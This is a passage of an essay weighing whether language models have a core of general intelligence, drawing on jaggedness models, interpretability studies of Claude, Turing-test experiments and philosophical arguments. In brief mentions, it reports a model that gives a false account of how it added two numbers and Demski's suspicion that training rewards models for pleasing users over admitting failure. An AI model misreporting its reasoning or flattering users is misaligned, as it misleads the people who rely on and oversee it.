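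Ruthenis is right that this kind of unevenness is less common in people, but it does exist. Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann found in 1985 that five Brazilian children who sold goods in the street got 98% of their sums right while selling. When the researchers later gave them similar sums as bare arithmetic, they got 37% right. The children had learned a method in one setting and didn't carry it over to another, which is roughly what Ruthenis thinks is wrong with the models, but few people would conclude that the children lacked general intelligence.

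Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, turns the idea of scattered points into mathematics. He places tasks along a line and assumes that a model knows the right answers at random points on it. Between two known points, the model makes the best estimate it can from both. If the gap between them has length X, and the task lies at distance d from one end, the expected squared error is

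d × (X − d) / X

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap of length X, where it is X/4. Gans compares this to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users similarly encounter a model's weak spots more often than a simple average of the gaps would suggest.

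Doubling the number of supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the error in the middle of each. But the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones, and the traveller still spends 80% of her time on them. In this model, more training improves reliability everywhere but leaves it just as uneven.

Another common reply is that failures disappear when the next model comes out, and many do. Mollick had asked several models for a map of how far one can travel from a city in a given time, and none produced anything halfway useful. *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, his post about the earlier Claude Fable 5, describes how that model took on the job in a session of several hours, retrieving over 2,200 specific flights. Gans would expect progress like this, along with new surprises elsewhere.

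However, Gans's conclusion follows from his assumptions that a model fills gaps between known answers and never learns a rule that covers the whole line. A model that learned how to add, for example, wouldn't need to know any particular sums. Gans shows that jaggedness would persist in a system without a core, but not whether actual models lack one.

Models have failed to check their own work across several generations, which makes this failure more informative than those that disappeared. GPT-4o didn't use its own check on a rhyme, the chess apps contained positions that a simple check would have rejected, and Fable 5.2 missed faults that it could fix in minutes. These cases differ in difficulty, and people tend to report striking failures, so they don't prove that models lack a single mechanism for coordinating their abilities. But self-checking seems a better place to look for that gap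 than any particular puzzle.

### Can a workaround replace a missing ability?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that a model's other abilities often hide the ones it lacks. Their AGI score gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
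| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The score for on-the-spot reasoning, Hendrycks and colleagues' closest counterpart to fluid intelligence, rose more than any other, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. They compare a mind to an engine whose horsepower is limited by its weakest parts, so improving the stronger parts further adds little.

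Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores for the ten abilities together, although their analogy implies that the weakest ability should limit the whole. If they used the lowest of the ten scores instead, both models would get zero and the progress between them wouldn't show. They admit that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired because it couldn't store memories, so they recommend publishing all ten results. But even all ten would be weak evidence of how well the abilities work together. Some of the tasks need several abilities, such as answering questions about a film, but few resemble days of work in which one has to decide what to do next.

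The analogy also makes it puzzling that people find these models so useful. Hendrycks and colleagues explain this with "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, users put whole documents or codebases into the prompt because the model can't store what it learned yesterday, and the model searches the web because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality, and that long prompts will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

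There is already some evidence against that prediction. Anthropic's account of how Fable 5.2 built an operating system over eight days suggests that notes and long prompts can make up for much of what a model lacks in memory. The account comes from the company, though, and programming suits this approach because software can test much of the work. Learning a new colleague's preferences over several weeks would be a better test of memory.

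People also use workarounds, and an accountant who keeps notes and looks up tax rules is still competent. A harness can similarly give a model memory and checks, and the choice of harness can change results greatly, as it did on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. So it seems unfair to say that an ability is missing merely because it lies outside the weights. A core depends on the model, rather than the harness's designer, deciding when to use the tool. In the Auden project, Mollick reports, the model had critic agents go over every word and fact-checkers compare its claims with the sources. The model did at least some of the organising, although its checks missed the problems of taste.

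Ruthenis takes the need for elaborate harnesses as strong evidence that language models have no seed of general agency. If they had one, he argues, even the simple harnesses of early 2023 would have brought it out. But those harnesses ran models like GPT-4, which Hendrycks and colleagues gave no points for on-the-spot reasoning, so the harnesses' failure is weak evidence about later models.

Ruthenis also predicts that small improvements will increasingly hide the underlying problem without fixing it. This is hard to test unless he can say where the problem will still show. His post does make some testable predictions, including that models trained by trial and reward will become reliable in certain settings and fail outside them. He also allows that his view might be wrong if AI "solved" mathematics. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection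 of very difficult problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* This makes his exception harder to ignore, though he needn't accept the result as solving mathematics, because he had expected models to beat FrontierMath as it stood in early 2025.

### Can developers fix the weaknesses one by one?

At Abram Demski's live debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an attendee objected to Demski's hope that researchers can fix one failure after another. The attendee said Demski could suggest a remedy for every weakness Benson-Tilsen named, but at some point he should expect weaknesses that nobody has named yet. The attendee compared this to whack-a-mole. People who worry about AI safety often make the same argument against fixing dangers one at a time.

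Demski thinks the comparison fails because a missed danger from a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and a missed weakness wouldn't. He adds that researchers don't have to find every remedy themselves, because once models are good enough at AI research, they can help fix the remaining weaknesses, even if they still have basic limitations compared with people.

The work of Kirgis and colleagues is a fairly direct test of that last claim. The models of mid-2026 could take over the engineering but not the choice of what to investigate, and Demski needs them to do both. Demski also expects researchers to think more creatively once models do the hard labour for them. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this could speed up research towards AGI, but doubts that it would more than double the pace. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is close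 to that limit. But Benson-Tilsen wouldn't accept the comparison, because he thinks AI companies are mostly not working on the ideas that AGI requires.

His main objection is that fixing weaknesses produces systems that do more tasks without becoming much more creative. He is interested in whether a mind can arrive at an idea itself. Children, he says, mostly form their own concept of a chair and then learn the word for it, while language models copy the concept from us. He also thinks that the models can't learn how to make discoveries from text, because even mathematicians rarely record their false starts and discarded ideas. Mineault and colleagues make a similar point about missing data, but they expect better data to help, while he thinks new algorithms are probably necessary.

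Demski complains that this is like "god-of-the-gaps" arguments, which treat whatever science hasn't explained yet as evidence of God. Someone who keeps pointing to what models can't do yet may mistake unfinished work for a fundamental limit. Demski asks Benson-Tilsen for concrete predictions, such as an analogy test that models should keep failing.

Demski acknowledges the weaknesses. He discussed category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, with a language model and found no flaw in its textbook explanations, but it made basic mistakes as soon as he asked a slightly unusual question. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, it often assumed what it was supposed to prove. He suspects that the model understands well what a valid step is, but that its training rewards giving people what they ask for over admitting failure. If so, the model can already check a proof, and developers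 could get it to do so by changing what they reward.

One way to judge between them is to test whether fixing one kind of failure also fixes others. Suppose a developer trains a model to check its chess positions with software. If the model also starts checking train times and drug doses, one fix has removed a whole class of failures, and Demski's method could work quite quickly. If it checks only chess positions, developers will need a separate fix for every kind of work, including kinds that don't exist yet.

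## What the inner workings of language models show

A language model may have one checking procedure or many, and this determines whether training it to check chess positions would also make it check train times. Researchers can investigate questions like this by recording the numbers inside a network while it works, changing some of them and seeing how the answer is affected.

### Modules with slots

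Ruthenis makes a specific guess about these internals in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He asks how a language model manages to complete these two lines:

vulpnftj = −1

3 + vulpnftj =

Models correctly answer 2, although "vulpnftj" almost certainly never appeared as a variable in their training data. Ruthenis suggests that training has built an arithmetic module containing a list of variables, each with a slot for a name and a slot for a value. The model puts "vulpnftj" in the name slot and −1 in the value slot, and the module then treats it like x or y. The model has learned from the prompt, but only information that fits a slot it already had.

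Ruthenis thinks language models do everything this way. He imagines a tree of modules. A low-level module records a variable's name, a higher one solves arithmetic equations, and one near the top handles mathematics in general. Other branches cover physics, philosophy and literary analysis. If you ask for thoughts on the meaning of life in the style of Genghis Khan, the model fills slots in several branches at once. The modules can be combined in an enormous number of ways, but only training can add a new one. He therefore thinks the models have a great deal of crystallized intelligence and no fluid intelligence.

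If he is right, researchers should find the same mechanisms in many contexts. They should also be able to replace what is in a slot and see the module process the replacement normally. But a system with a core would probably reuse mechanisms too, so neither finding would be much evidence for or against a core. Unlike its rivals, his view predicts that no new module forms while a model is in use.

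Even this prediction is less clear than it looks, because a model that can combine its modules freely enough might be able to do whatever a new module would. Similarly, a computer's processor has a fixed set of instructions but runs programs that nobody had thought of when it was made. Ruthenis accepts that mastery of a hundred board games may carry over to the next one, and that such generalisation leads "in the limit" to full general intelligence. He objects that this may be a prohibitively inefficient way to get there.

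### Tracing a two-step inference

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers dealt with this in four steps:

1. They trained a second network to imitate much of the model's processing with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many stand for something a person can name, such as Texas.
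2. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer.
3. They dropped the unimportant features and grouped those with similar meanings, which gave them a simple diagram.
4. They returned to the original model, suppressed or activated a group of features, and checked whether the answer changed as the diagram implied.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced the capital of California. Models often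 fail to combine two facts without writing out the steps, but this one succeeded. The researchers also found signs that it used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues found shared machinery across languages too. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. The replacement wasn't a perfect fit, since they had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength. In separate experiments, they changed "small" to "hot", and changed the output language while leaving the rest of the task alone. This looks much like a module with slots for an operation, a word and a language.

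To add 36 and 59, the model combined two routes. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other found the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table (6 and 9 give a number ending in 5). Together these gave 95. The same table entry was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers substituted the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the one instead of the method it had used, so its own account can't replace an examination of its inner workings.

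These are selected successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also doesn't explain the model's attention, the part of the network that moves information from one place in the text to another. That is a serious gap if the core is an organising mechanism, because much of what such a mechanism would do is control which information goes where.

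### A shared workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as many specialised processors that work mostly in isolation. At any moment, a little of their information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. We can then talk about that information, hold it in mind and use it for whatever we are doing. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, write that the workspace lets processors "flexibly assemble to perform novel tasks". If so, a workspace could plausibly be a core of general intelligence, or at least part of one.

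Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something similar in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They began by looking for ideas that a model is ready to put into words. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in h at one layer would affect the final layer, where the model chooses its next word. They included effects on later words, and averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts:

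J = average of (change in h at the final layer) / (change in h at this layer)

Each layer has its own J, a large table of numbers because h has many entries. Multiplying the current h by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words the model is disposed to say at some point if the context calls for them. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of h that a small number of such words can account for.

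For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-space contained "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of h pointed towards "spider" and how much towards "ant", then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

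If the J-space is a workspace, many processes should be able to use the same item in it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in the J-space while the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked only 76 times, or 101 times when their strength was doubled. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the method doesn't detect them properly.

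Another experiment shows that the model does not need the workspace for some tasks. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
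| Notice a French sentence in the passage | Noticed | Noticed |

The model needed the workspace to answer questions about the language, but not to write in that language. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division with line lengths. When the model was only continuing a text with regular line breaks, it broke lines at about the right place, but no character count appeared in the J-space. The count did appear when they asked the model for it.

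The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly, removing the ten most active words at each position across a range of layers, to see which abilities failed together. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text. It became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, analogies, summaries, sonnets and questions that require an unstated intermediate step. Since it could still find answers in a text, these losses don't just come from failing to understand the questions.

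One intervention damaged a range of quite different abilities, which is the best evidence here that they share something. However, the shared part may only pass information between them. Cutting an office's telephone lines would disrupt every project that involves two departments, even though the lines don't manage the projects. The model also solved school mathematics problems much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps did some of the workspace's job. Anthropic says in its plain-language summary that without the J-space the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which overstates results that varied this much by task.

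The J-space has some of the structure we would expect from the theory. It is active mainly in the middle layers and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in h. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time. The next layer amplified J-space contents up to ten times as much as random patterns. One percent of the attention components in the relevant layers seemed to specialise in passing these contents along. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues implanted a concept and asked the model what it detected. The model reported the concept 54% of the time normally and 9% of the time with those components switched off.

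The parallel with the brain is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues did not find the separate, specialised processors that are supposed to share the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache add that the brain keeps an idea active by circulating signals, while information in a language model passes through the layers only once for each token. The model can carry a thought further by writing words and reading them back, but this conveys much less information.

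All of this concerns access to information, meaning whether a system can report it and reason with it. It doesn't establish that the model experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. Dehaene and Naccache, who also urge caution in comparing the model with a human mind, hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace. Many people reject that view.

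The two neuroscientists aren't entirely independent judges, since their theory inspired the research and their questions influenced the paper as it was written. Anthropic was also studying its own models. But it has released code that works on open models, and *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on one of them.

### One concept or many copies

A network can give good answers without being well organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. Each takes a point's position and gives its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, without a fixed goal. The researchers trained the other to copy the finished picture, using the same general method that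 developers use to train language models.

The skull is nearly symmetrical. The bred network represents that symmetry early and uses the same machinery for both sides. When the researchers varied one of its weights, the mouth opened or an eye winked, and the result was still a skull. The trained network doesn't represent the symmetry until its last layer, and varying any of its weights distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent interfere with each other.

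They suspect that language models have the same fault. If a model did arithmetic separately for calculus and physics, a better method learned in one would not help in the other. The damage should be worst where training data are sparse, because that is where a model most needs general principles to handle unfamiliar cases.

There is little evidence for this in language models. A language model has to handle an enormous variety of text with a limited number of weights, which should favour reuse, whereas a network that has to reproduce one picture gains little from finding the simplest description of it. Kumar and colleagues' main example from a language model is an old one from GPT-3. The model correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but in three more it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. They conclude that it used different machinery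 for the two sums. But they didn't look inside the model, so it may have used the same machinery both times, with the animal words causing the error.

The same addition feature worked for both a bare sum and a journal citation, which counts against the idea that arithmetic is fractured throughout. The shortcut alongside the Dallas inference suggests that models do have some duplicate routes, but a single model can have both these and shared features. Kumar and colleagues warn that the fault may be hidden in larger models because they cover nearly every case, and then only studies of their internals could reveal it.

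### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A well-organised representation helps only if it reaches the part of the network that needs it. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. The same is true of finding information in the J-space. "Spanish" was present there when the model continued the Spanish passage, yet changing it made no difference. The model did that task perfectly well by other means.

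A language model can also be limited by failing to use information it has. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that language models represent facts about a person in one format while the text is discussing that person and in another if the person came up earlier. The models could use only facts in the first format to answer explicit questions. GPT-4o's failure to use its own check on a rhyme might have a similar cause, but the study of GPT-4o tested only the model's answers.

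*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studies the problem in a game with known rules. The player sees weights distributed among five boxes and must predict what kind of board will come next, which depends on the total in the first box and on earlier boards. A network trained only to make these predictions retained little information beyond what the predictions required. A probe could read the first box's total from the network with 97 to 98% accuracy, but the other totals with only 5 to 10%.

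In another experiment, Tsiokos gave networks the exact totals. The networks misread at most 2 of the 24,435 possible boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. The information was equally accurate in both cases, but the networks used the first form more reliably. The study is a single-author preprint, and its networks were tiny and not language models. Tsiokos says larger systems still need to be tested for the same behavior. The experiment illustrates well how a system can have the right information and still go wrong, but for now it is only weak evidence that this explains jaggedness in language models.

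### What these methods could detect

A shared workspace is compatible with a core, and also with many modules that exchange information, such as Minsky's society of simple agents. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know what determines which information enters the workspace and what happens to it next. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the contents depend on the question, so the model must select them somehow, but they haven't identified the mechanism. If a single mechanism selected the contents for every kind of task, it would look like an organising core.

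The method also can't yet show how ideas relate to each other. It produces a list of single words, so for Ruthenis's example it might list a variable and a negative number without showing that the model had assigned the number to the variable. It could also miss a new concept that has no one-word name, or show it only as scattered fragments.

Ruthenis predicted a problem of this sort in 2023. He argued that tools designed for a fixed set of modules would overlook a mechanism that makes new ones, especially while that mechanism was weak and had little influence on what the system did. Failing to find a core is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one. For the same reason, his claim that language models lack a core is hard to check by examining their inner workings.

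Researchers could test this by defining an unfamiliar operation in a prompt and looking for an internal representation of it that several different tasks use. They could then replace that representation, as they did with France and China, and see whether all the tasks changed together. Ruthenis could reply that the model had merely filled slots it already had. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that no combination of the model's existing features could represent the operation, and nobody has a complete enough list of any large model's features to show that.

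## What passing as human-level proves

Researchers can't yet confirm or rule out a core by looking inside a language model, so most people judge models by what they do. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines this way in 1950. In his imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge they are human. Turing thought that if judges couldn't reliably pick out the person, we would have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine.

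### Five minutes of conversation

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2023) found that judges in a public online test took GPT-4 with its best prompt for a person in 49.7% of games, and took real people for people in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which each judge talked to either a person or a machine for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and real people for people 67% of the time.

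Turing's own version is harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a person. When other researchers tried this with older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's version with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Participants took turns as the judge and the human contestant. The judge chatted with both contestants at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human.

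The machines included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. If someone mentions their father, for example, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of him. Jones and Bergen used it to check that the judges weren't just guessing, since guessing would give every machine a score of about 50%.

| System | Instructions | Judges chose it over the person (students) | (Prolific) | Overall |
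|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Play a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen repeated their student study with participants from Prolific, and in both studies judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. The result therefore doesn't depend on one group of judges, although the same team ran both studies with almost the same design.

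The instructions in the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, from 36% to 73%. They described a shy 19-year-old character who likes video games and doesn't know much about the world. They also told the model to leave out full stops and apostrophes, use a little slang and usually write fewer than five words. These instructions didn't make the model more intelligent, and if anything they called for it to show less of its knowledge.

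GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but did no better at passing as human. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk about things like jobs and daily life. When judges decided a contestant was human because it didn't know something, they were right unusually often. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and measures intelligence only indirectly.

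They also argue that the models can't have won by simple tricks alone, because a winning model has to seem more human than the actual person beside it. This isn't very convincing, since a style that judges associate with people could easily beat a real person who writes in careful, complete sentences. GPT-4.5's score of 73% even suggests that judges could tell it apart from a person. An indistinguishable model would have scored about 50%, so the judges were probably noticing some difference and misreading it.

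### A machine that looks up its replies

A longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass by style. But the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even a perfect performance wouldn't prove that a machine was intelligent. He began by setting aside the judges, since a simple program can fool them and they might also reject an intelligent machine for its odd style. He considered the idea that conversational intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might type. Then he described a machine that has this capacity:

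1. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's replies make sense.
2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
3. The judge answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.
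4. The machine continues in this way until the hour is up.

The programmers could give the machine a consistent personality by writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Block says the machine would still have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, a programmer would have thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant moves all come from the grandmasters.

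The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible sequences of 100 words, and people can say 100 words in under a minute. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations to store, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Block's rough figure for an hour of conversation is 10^1500.

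Block accepts that the machine may be physically impossible, but he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. That definition applies to every possible thing with the capacity, including things that will never exist. He points out that we can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive even if we don't have a better one.

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially as a problem gets longer. One could add this to the definition and count a system as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without such a search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

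He adds that a computer could imitate you by calculating the movement of every particle in your body, without any exponential search, and he doubts that such a computer would be intelligent. This example is weaker than the first, because many people would say that such a detailed simulation would reproduce whatever makes you intelligent, while hardly anyone would say this about a table.

The size of Block's lookup table matters if we treat passing as evidence of intelligence, not as its definition. A language model with a trillion weights could store only a tiny fraction of the conversations it might have, so it has to work out most of its replies. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment supports this, since replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. Block's machine, which looks up every reply, is therefore a poor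 description of a language model.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin says that language models have made Block's point more practical. He thinks they prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being bigger than the universe. But his argument assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The lookup table shows that a system can give good answers without being intelligent, but this doesn't establish that a machine that works out its answers in some other way is unintelligent.

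Block's argument doesn't support the idea of a single core either, because he thinks many kinds of processing could produce intelligence, though looking up stored replies isn't one of them. He imagines meeting Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

### When a test measures more than itself

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it was designed to measure. A driving examiner, for example, watches someone drive around a few streets for 40 minutes, then gives her a licence to drive at night, in the rain and in cities she has never visited. This works fairly well because people who learn to drive well enough to pass usually learn more than the examiner sees. If a machine passed by memorising the examiner's route, we would learn very little about how it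 would drive elsewhere.

The same driving test can therefore be valid for people and invalid for a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this point about IQ tests, on which language models can already beat the average person. In people, skill at visual and verbal puzzles may go together with more general abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this is at best a correlation found in one species, so we can't assume it holds for an AI.

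Suppose you think a system is as likely as not to have some wider ability. Imagine 200 such systems, 100 with the ability and 100 without, and suppose 95% of those with the ability pass a test.

| Systems without the ability that pass | All systems that pass | Chance that one that passes has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 95 + 5 = 100 | 95/100 = 95% |
| 80 in 100 | 95 + 80 = 175 | 95/175 = 54% |

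In the first case, passing raises the probability that a system has the ability from 50% to 95%. In the second, it raises the probability only to 54%, although systems with the ability pass equally often in both cases. Failing is stronger evidence than passing in the second case, where 5 systems with the ability and 20 without it fail. A system that fails therefore has a 5/25 = 20% chance of having the ability.

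Passing several weak tests can provide strong evidence. Each pass in the second case multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Ten passes multiply them by about 5.6, which raises the probability from 50% to 85%. This assumes that systems without the ability pass each test for unrelated reasons. If they were trained on thousands of similar exams and can pass all ten because of that, the other nine passes add little evidence to the first.

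The figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find for language models. To measure how often systems without general intelligence pass a test, we would need a set of systems that everyone agrees lack it, but people disagree about whether the relevant systems do. Benson-Tilsen uses the term "missing update" for the mistake of leaving this rate unchanged after seeing a model pass.

We can at least check whether a test predicts what it should. Employers can see whether people who did well on an exam also do well in the job, and researchers can give a model the work its scores suggest it can do. Kirgis and colleagues did roughly this with open-ended research, and found that a model's good engineering didn't guarantee good choices about what to try next.

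### The dispute in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*, answered yes. Chen is a philosopher, and his three co-authors work on computer science, linguistics and philosophy. (One of them is Leon Bergen, a different person from the Benjamin Bergen who tested GPT-4.5.) Their argument goes roughly like this:

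1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning real skill in them.
2. Individual people are the standard. Nobody is perfect or can do everything, so an AI doesn't have to be perfect or do everything either.
3. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
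4. The best language models converse like people and also perform at expert level in several fields.
5. So they have general intelligence in the sense in which individual people have it.

Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, says it sorts the evidence into three levels. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the commentary doesn't require because hardly anyone achieves it. Chen and his co-authors think the models have reached the first two levels.

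Their best answer to critics is that many of the flaws said to disqualify language models would also disqualify people. Language models make things up, but people also have false memories and repeat them confidently. The models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. They need far more data than a child does, but someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one.

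The chess example is the weakest of these. It is true of skill, but Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, so on his definition the faster learner is more intelligent. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story raises a problem with the argument about bodies. The commentary defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then says it would be biased towards humans to count the tasks that need a body.

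Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, say that Chen and his co-authors confuse performance with intelligence. They also have several premises:

1. "Artificial general intelligence" originally meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations. Some people have since weakened the term to mean high scores on tests, or the ability to do valuable work.
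2. Developers can train models for particular tests, and tests leave out much of the mess of real life.
3. Very different processes can produce the same behavior. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even ones they haven't seen before, without having a person's concept of a person.
4. So high scores, even on many tests, don't show that a model has general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' best evidence is a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people frequently became less confident or declined to give a firm answer, while the models tended to give confident ones. They also cite a study of medical questions, in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing. A correct answer given without that information may be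 a good guess, but it doesn't show that the model can interpret the information.

Their economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite 2023 studies that found AI could do few of the tasks in a typical job, and the small share of companies that report worthwhile returns. The studies are older than the models in dispute, and a company may get poor returns from a capable system because it hasn't worked out how to use it.

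The reply also overstates its case when it says that similar behavior alone gives "no insight" into the process behind it. Passing a test is some evidence of an ability if systems with the ability pass more often than systems without it. The news comparison is itself a study of behavior, since it found a difference by examining confidence as well as verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have shown that some behavior is much more informative than a final score, and Chen and his co-authors could accept that.

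Their appeal to history has a similar problem. They cite Legg and Hutter's measure as an example of the original, demanding idea of general intelligence. The measure requires an agent to do well in a wide range of environments, but it counts only the rewards, not how the agent gets them. Failing in new environments would therefore count against the models, but if they succeed, the measure gives no reason to look for a better mechanism.

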